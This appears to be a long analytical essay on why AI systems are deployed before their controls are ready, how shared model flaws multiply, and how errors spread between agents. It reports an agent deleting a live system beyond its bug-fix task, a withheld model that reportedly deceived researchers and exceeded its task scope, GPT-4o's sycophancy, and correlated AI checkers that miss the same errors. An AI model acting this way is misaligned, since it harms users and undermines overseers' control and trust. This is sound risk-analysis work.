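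## Why capable systems are deployed before their controls are ready

Narayanan and Kapoor describe commercial reasons for companies to control their AI systems. If those reasons were strong enough, companies would wait to deploy systems until their controls were ready, and the second premise, that people deploy capable systems too early, would be false. How strong the reasons are depends largely on who bears the losses when a system fails.

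### A firm that pays for its own failures

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that bears all of its own losses. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d), which covers monitoring, detecting intrusions and responding to them. It cannot quickly change the AI's capability (θ), its own readiness to make good use of the AI (μ), or the severity of a breach (λ), which depends on access rules and barriers between data stores that the firm built up over years.

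Capability affects damage through what Choi calls authority exposure, meaning the data a system can reach, the work processes it touches and the decisions it may make without asking. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. It could do this only because it had the authority to delete that system.

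Choi assumes that firms give more authority to more capable systems to get the most value from them, and that firms' controls are too immature to separate authority from capability. Choi calls this lag the governance-capability gap. It is narrower than the capability-control gap because it concerns only a firm's own controls on what its systems can reach and do.

The firm's profit is

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

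The first term is the value of deployment. The second is the cost of reorganising work around AI, which rises faster as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss, where the fraction is the probability of a breach and λαθ is the damage it does. The last is the security budget.

For any level of deployment, the best security budget is α(√(λθ) − 1), or zero if λθ is 1 or less. Putting that back into the profit equation gives the best level of deployment for a firm that finds security spending worthwhile:

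α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Greater capability adds value through θ, but it also increases the security burden, 2√(λθ). When θ is smaller than λ, the burden grows faster than the value, so the firm deploys less as AI improves. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

In Choi's illustration for healthcare, λ and μ are both 2. With an old system (θ = 0.5), a hospital deploys at a level of 1.50, spends nothing on AI security and earns 1.13. With a frontier system (θ = 2), it deploys at 1.00, compared with 4 if breaches were impossible. It also spends 1.00 on security and earns only 0.50, so it is better off keeping the old system. Deployment rises once θ passes 2 and reaches 1.68 when θ is 5.

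The units are arbitrary. Choi derived λ from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach, setting the global average to 1 for convenience. The healthcare average is $9.77 million, about twice the global average. The example shows that the effect is possible, but it is not evidence that real hospitals are cutting back.

### What the result depends on

The paradox arises only if authority grows with capability. If a hospital replaced the model behind its appointment system with a more capable one but left the permissions unchanged, a breach would do no more damage than before. Choi accepts this and presents the link as a condition that holds in some firms. Nobody knows how common the condition is, because no dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability.

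The paradox also disappears when λ is 1 or less. Choi's retailer has a λ of 0.71, and its deployment rises with every improvement, from 2.15 when θ is 0.5 to 4.23 when θ is 5. Until θ reaches about 1.4, the retailer also spends nothing on security for its AI, because security would cost more than the losses it would prevent. A firm with little to lose can therefore rationally choose a loosely governed setting.

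Choi leaves out AI's usefulness for defence, which might weaken the paradox, and attackers' ability to adapt, which might strengthen it. For small failures, a more serious omission is that people may not know the risk they are taking. The firm in Choi's model knows how severe a breach would be, but Yue did not know that a bigger inbox would make her agent lose its instruction. A firm that expects only half of its true losses makes the same choices as a firm that pays only half of them.

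### When outsiders bear part of the harm

If an agent leaks medical records, the patients bear some of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to them.

We can use Choi's equations to calculate how much this matters. Suppose breaches at the hospital do the same total damage as before, but the hospital pays for half and patients bear the rest. The hospital then acts as if λ were 1, when it is actually 2.

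| Who pays | AI system | Deployment | Security spending | Hospital's profit | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays all | Old (θ = 0.5) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Hospital pays all | Frontier (θ = 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hospital pays half | Old (θ = 0.5) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Hospital pays half | Frontier (θ = 2) | 2.17 | 0.90 | 2.36 | 6.14 |

A hospital that pays for all the harm its system causes keeps the old system, but an equally competent hospital with access to the same technology upgrades if it pays for only half. Upgrading raises its profit from 2.00 to 2.36 and triples the total expected harm. Patients bear 3.07 of that harm, more than the hospital's entire profit, so the hospital and its patients together would be better off with no AI.

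Choi reaches a similar result for a financial firm whose breaches hurt outsiders as much as they hurt the firm. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84, while a regulator who could limit deployment but not direct the firm's security spending would choose 0.26.

Other industries have ways to make companies bear the cost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug makers, which must test their products extensively before selling them and also face liability and pressure from insurers. Most AI applications go through little or no approval, liability law for them is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe they are. AI companies therefore more often bear only part of the cost, like the hospital that pays half.

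### Racing between developers

Choi's firm also has no competitors. Choi notes that rivals could push a firm into adopting a frontier system it would be better off without. Developers face similar pressure, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits from progress, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took roughly this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. In the model, however, if a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped,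 it gains too little by stopping first, and both may continue until the disaster happens. They also continue if neither trusts the other to be rational enough to stop.

Secrecy makes restraint even harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment. The longer a firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempted it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly.

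In both models, firms slow down only because they fear a disaster that would ruin them all. An agent that deletes a customer's email poses no such threat, so firms in the models have no reason to slow down to prevent it. Real developers do have a reason, since they lose customers who are unhappy, but it is weaker than the fear of ruin.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months, but the same progress would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The rule would also reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Each lab races partly because it bears only its own share of the danger its speed adds, much as the hospital bears only half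 of the harm from its breaches. Competition for commercial leadership explains more of the difference than this shared danger does. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of competition that would make labs race at that speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule could matter if the scenario is right, but it is little evidence of whether labs race this hard. It also does not cover the ordinary office deployments where most small failures occur.

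Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

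Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. Players behaved much the same at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor of a player's move was the rival's last move. In the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Setbacks affected only the players themselves, so the experiment did not test whether people take more risks when strangers would bear the consequences.

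### What companies report about their own AI

Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec does not say who paid for the survey, but the only executive quoted is the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

For each of five kinds of AI, more than half of the respondents said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59 percent. Some of these deployments may still be tightly governed, since a refund agent with a firm $20 cap also acts within defined rules without review. It is more worrying that 25 percent of companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported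 a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

These managers seem to care about control. About 45 percent put governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26 percent for deploying AI as fast as possible. But 87 percent wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91 percent of that group, or about 79 percent of all respondents, also wanted more effective controls. An executive can speed up approvals with a memo, while better controls take engineering work, so a company that wants both may well get the faster approvals first.

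Controls can also weaken after deployment. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in security and related fields and found that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45 percent of respondents believed that people at their company used AI output without checking it.

Choi quotes a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, without saying who funded it. In that survey, 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, and only 22 percent applied access-control frameworks consistently. IBM, which sells security products, reported in 2025 that 97 percent of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure leaves out organisations that had no incident, which may have lacked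 the controls almost as often.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cite a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. They warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Consultancies and security companies gain when managers believe that AI is spreading quickly and that their controls are inadequate. The surveys are evidence that weak controls are common, but they are less reliable as a measure of how common.

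### What developers disclose

A careful buyer would need to know how an agent behaves and how to stop it. The latest edition of the Index records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by December 31, 2025. It therefore doesn't cover the 2026 concern over OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, such as test results, protective limits and known incidents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that the project's website, the AI Agent Index, lists at the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

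Developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the agents' safeguards themselves. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. Still, a buyer can't rely on a test whose results are secret, and a developer gains little from thorough testing if customers can't tell its product from an untested one.

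The entries on stopping an agent are the most relevant to Yue's problem. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that run autonomously, including products from IBM and HubSpot, had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, a manager can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, and so may hesitate to act when a single agent misbehaves. Platforms on which companies build their own agents also tend to make protective limits optional, which leaves the decision to customers who may know much less than the developer about how the agent can fail.

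### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers do sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

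This is evidence that competition does not always force a release. OpenAI had a standard, tests that the model could fail, and people with the authority to cancel a launch, and it used them to hold back a product that customers would probably have wanted. It also had good commercial reasons to be careful. An agent that deceived its users would have damaged OpenAI's reputation, so the company would have borne much of the loss, as Choi's firm does. Waiting also meant giving up fairly little, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

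One cancelled launch is weak evidence of how often developers hold back, because the public rarely hears about models a company drops or doubts it overrules. The decision was also voluntary, and OpenAI could apply a lower standard next time.

A developer's release decision also only partly determines what happens later, because customers set the model's permissions. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone, but a company that installs a released model can still give it permission to delete live systems without running its own tests or assigning anyone to stop the model.

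## How one flaw in a shared model reaches many users at once

The third premise is that failures in deployed systems multiply. In the simplest case, customers install the same released model, along with its flaws, and thousands of copies can then make the same mistake without any contact between them.

The number of errors to expect depends on four quantities:

expected errors = copies × actions per hour × error probability × hours until stopped

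A clerk who makes 20 decisions an hour and gets one in a thousand wrong will make 20 × 0.001 × 8 = 0.16 errors in an eight-hour day, or about one every six working days. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an equally accurate agent, and each copy makes 600 decisions an hour, together they will make 10,000 × 600 × 0.001 × 8 = 48,000 errors in the same eight hours, or 100 a minute.

Stopping the agents after one hour would limit the damage to 6,000 errors. If they made errors a tenth as often but still took eight hours to stop, the total would be 4,800, which is about the same improvement. The gain in accuracy is easier to lose, though. If the company responds to it by running ten times as many copies, the total returns to 48,000.

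The formula gives only an average. If the errors are independent, the total will be close to 48,000 every day, and someone will probably notice within the first hour. But in an extreme case of correlated failure, the agents are perfect on 999 days out of 1,000 and wrong about everything on the remaining day, perhaps because none of them can read a particular date format. The long-run average is the same, but 48 million errors arrive in one day, possibly after years without a fault. A month's trial would almost certainly find nothing.

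### Why shared flaws defeat checking

A company might add automated checkers to catch the agents' errors. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent, so 48 of the 48,000 errors would get through. If the checkers are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10 percent. The second and third checkers would then catch nothing that the first missed, and 4,800 errors would get through.

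Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere between these cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent checkers would both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. This figure could rise to at most 5 percent, if the weaker checker repeated every error of the better one. A correlation of 0.26 gives about 2.2 percent, more than four times the independent figure.

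A common remedy is to use a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so choosing a checker well can help a lot, but model family is a poor guide to which one to choose.

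Operators can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they can ask two checkers whether Lima is north of Quito and, separately, whether it is south of Quito. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept north and reject south, their answers are consistent but wrong, and the test misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes trained on both claims of such pairs often made this kind of consistent error.

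### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, where each question had three wrong options, when two models were both wrong they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. If that pattern holds, models will become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the agreement, since two good models will tend to give the same correct answer when the key is wrong.

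Agreement among models that are wrong doesn't show how often they are all wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with a panel of nine AI judges labelling 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges, r, into a number of independent votes:

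effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges who are just as correlated cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The consequences for users are clearest when a wrong answer has legal weight. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user would already have to know Colombian law to tell which one.

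The figure for forecasting is higher but deserves less weight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

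Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlation between models affects job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Shared flaws may not explain the whole difference, because any sensible recruiter might have rejected some of those applicants and the simulated firms all used the same job description. But when models' rankings are correlated, an applicant whom one model underrates for a bad reason is less likely to find another firm that ranks them higher.

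### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Models differ more in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

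In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent at maximum effort. Its October report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of all its answers are wrong. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, even though it would be useless. In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12 percent wrongly.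 That is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is above 50 percent, although it was wrong on only about one question in eight.

The questions are also harder than most of what people ask. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The test measures knowledge stored in the model, which users can often supplement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) mentions web search as one way to do this, though it only helps if the model can identify what to search for. A company whose customers ask about obscure products might still see more errors than the benchmark results would lead it to expect.

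The differences between models would matter in a large deployment. The 10,000 agents make 48 million decisions in eight hours. Suppose one in a hundred, or 480,000, depends on a fact the model doesn't have. If the benchmark rates carried over, GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 283,000 of these wrong and Gemini 4 Argon about 19,000. But Argon would also leave about 461,000 without a full answer. Somebody would have to deal with those, so a company short of staff might well prefer Astra, which guesses more often.

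### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flaw can also appear suddenly in a product that people already trust. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

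The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both explanations are the company's own, and it called the longer one an early assessment.

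OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

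The A/B test was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which training had already rewarded the model for winning. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on it, and a second test of the same kind would probably have given the same false reassurance. The expert testers were judging something different, but OpenAI overruled them.

The rollout finished on Friday, and OpenAI monitored use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took most of that time to notice the problem. Because the company expected the change to be subtle, it had not announced the update in advance,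 so users had little reason to suspect that the model's encouragement had changed.

Nobody has published a count of the people who acted on bad advice. If one in 10,000 weekly users did, that would be 50,000 people. Still, OpenAI could remove the flaw almost as fast as it had spread it, because the model ran on systems the company controlled.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also runs one software system in many places, but under closer public supervision. It needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

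Waymo's robotaxis could all share a flaw even though their average safety record is good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

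On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as one had done eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo reported these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone. The filing covers 3,871 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. Because the cars share software, a mistake by one is a reason to suspect the whole fleet.

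Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents. The company owns every affected car, so it could repair them all remotely. It began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway trips on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29.

The repair did not end the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 incident to November 5. KQED's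 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week, which fits the three incidents on November 9. The DMV therefore acted either six days or about two days after the Route 101 incident.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The company also issued two recalls, each appearing to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. The other, for the closed lanes, still had no software remedy on November 30, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways.

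### What the regulators changed

In May, Waymo halted freeway driving within a day, by its own decision. Regulators did not directly make this first stop happen sooner, though Waymo may have acted so quickly partly because it knew the DMV could restrict its permit. The public record isn't enough to tell whether that was a factor.

Federal oversight did not prevent the fault from returning either. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's letter about the June recall, requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. That schedule is too slow for software, though it might suit a recall in which owners bring their cars to a garage over several years. The closed-lane incidents had resumed within about five months of the May stop.

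The DMV's order in November made more difference. It ended Waymo's freeway service in California, which the company had kept running while its cars entered closed lanes eight times in about five weeks. In June, Waymo had judged its own repair good enough and returned to the freeways 37 days after stopping. This time, the restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its correction works.

Federal reporting rules also made the dates and cause of the spring failures public. OpenAI's two accounts gave more detail about what had gone wrong inside the company, but OpenAI chose what to include and when to publish.

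The DMV had an advantage that a regulator of chatbots would lack, because road crews, police and other motorists can see a car in a closed lane. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a popular video, filmed by another driver, of the car trying to pass the highway patrol. A sycophantic reply usually reaches one person, who may be pleased with it, and the pattern becomes clear only to someone who can examine many conversations together.

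## How an error passes from one agent to the next

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes because they all ran the same faulty software, not because one car passed the mistake to another. In a multi-agent system, where agents read and use one another's output, one agent's mistake can also spread to others. Suppose six agents are preparing a grant application, and one of them misreads the deadline of March 13 as March 31. If a second agent uses that date to schedule the budget review for March 20, the application will be late.

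*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how often agents accept each other's mistakes when researchers did not plant them. One model answered a question and passed its answer to a second model, which had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure. In 2,667 cases, the second model could answer correctly without the message. Receiving the message led it to a wrong answer in 297 of these cases, or 11.1 percent. In the worst of 25 combinations of model and task, the figure was 32 percent. The second model mostly copied the first model's error, giving the same wrong answer in 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined closely.

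The 11.1 percent includes questions that the first model got right, so a wrong message must do damage more often than that. Obvious remedies did little. Labelling the message as unverified made no clear difference on the question sets where the researchers tried it, and neither did telling the second model to put its evidence first. Letting the second model answer before it saw the message did not protect it either. A more accurate first model made fewer mistakes to copy, but the second model still copied some of them.

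### A model of adoption

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads when such copying repeats across a whole team. An agent adopts the claim if its output states it as true or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The agent that schedules the review for March 20 has therefore adopted the wrong deadline, even though it never wrote that deadline down.

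The model needs three ingredients. The matrix A records who reads whom, with a_ij equal to 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. The adoption probability, β, is the chance that an agent takes over a false claim from one agent whose output it reads. The correction rate, δ, is the chance per round that an agent drops a false claim it holds. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim after round t, then

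s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold the claim and adopted it from a colleague. The symbol ∏ multiplies the chances that each colleague fails to pass the claim on, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.37, if an agent reads two colleagues who both hold the claim, the chance that neither passes it on is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, so the agent adopts it with probability of about 0.60.

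### When a false claim starts to grow

While hardly anyone holds the claim, the rule becomes much simpler. Almost every agent is still free to adopt it, so 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1. Two colleagues will rarely pass it on in the same round, so the bracket is roughly β times the sum of the colleagues' probabilities. With s(t) as the list of all the agents' probabilities, and I as the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged,

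s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

Whether this list grows depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the number of routes through the network eventually multiplies with each further step. If six agents all read one another, each agent has five readers, so every route branches into five and ρ(A) = 5. If five workers instead exchange messages only with a manager, a claim goes from the manager to all five workers, and each worker can only send it back to the manager. The number of routes then multiplies by five every two steps, so ρ(A) is the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

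Each round therefore multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), which combines what agents retain with what they newly take over. The factor is greater than 1, and the claim spreads, when

βρ(A) > δ

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 in one test of five agents that all read one another. If the six agents with the grant application behaved the same way, βρ(A) would be 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, which is 74 times δ. If one of the six started out certain of the wrong deadline, each of the others would adopt it with probability 0.37 after one round.

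In the second round, each of those five reads the first agent, which still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and the other four, which each hold it with probability 0.37. The probability that none of these five sources passes it on is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)⁴, or about 0.355. An agent that did not adopt the claim in the first round therefore adopts it in the second with probability 0.645. The overall probability that each agent holds the claim after the second round is 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.645, or about 0.77, and a third round raises it to 0.94. The simplified rule gives 1.27 for the second round, which is impossible for a probability. The rule can help predict whether a claim will start to spread, but not how far it will spread.

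In this team, better correction alone could not reverse the inequality, because βρ(A) is 1.85 and δ, a probability, cannot exceed 1. Even if an agent always dropped a false claim after one round, it would already have passed the claim to nearly two others. The team would have to reduce either β or the number of agents that read one another. If δ stayed at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.005, so that agents accepted fewer than one in 200 of the false claims they read.

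### Chains and hubs

The condition βρ(A) > δ fails for one of the most common arrangements, a one-way chain in which a researcher agent passes its work to a writer, the writer to an editor, and so on. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) = 0 however high β is. Errors still travel down the chain, but the condition misses them because the spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, and a chain may publish the wrong deadline after one pass. If each agent works once and β is 0.92, a claim survives four handoffs with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72 percent.

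The full update rule doesn't have this problem. With six agents, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, it gives the following average adoption among the five agents that did not start with the claim.

| Who reads whom | Where the error starts | ρ(A) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | Any agent | 5 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Manager and five workers | Manager | 2.24 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
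| Manager and five workers | One worker | 2.24 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| One-way chain | First agent | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The manager's error reaches all five workers at once, while a worker's error reaches the other workers only if the manager accepts it. The network and its spectral radius are the same in both cases, so an operator could not use ρ(A) alone to decide which agent to check most carefully.

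Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, take an approach that also covers one-way workflows. Their model, REPA, starts from pairs of runs on the same question, one with a planted error and one without. For each agent, it estimates how strongly a change in the input alters the output. It then adds up the effects along every route that the workflow actually contains:

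total effect = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

Here W holds the strength of each direct link, and L is the number of links in the longest route. If three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of a change, 0.36 of it reaches the end. The sum ends at the longest route, so it needs no threshold. REPA's predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the intermediate steps.

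The values of β and δ in the table may be unreliable. Xie and colleagues estimated them by giving one agent a random codeword and counting how many of the five agents repeated it over five rounds. A codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has no reason to reject it. The model fit the results closely, but it had two adjustable parameters for each network and only four later rounds to match.

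The estimates of β also varied, from 0.37 where everyone read everyone to 0.67 around a hub and 0.92 in a one-way chain, where the codeword reached 92 percent of agents on average. If β measured only how readily an agent accepts what it reads, it should have been about the same in all three arrangements. Perhaps an agent with one message to read copies it more faithfully than an agent with four. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that a β measured in one team holds in another. Xie and colleagues call the ratio βρ(A)/δ a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

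### Planted errors in six frameworks

Developers usually build teams of agents with ready-made software called a framework. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, each with a team of only a few agents. They arranged the agents in a chain in LangChain and MetaGPT, around a manager in CrewAI and LangGraph, and in a shared conversation in AutoGen and CAMEL. They then altered the standing instructions of the agent that started the work to include a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

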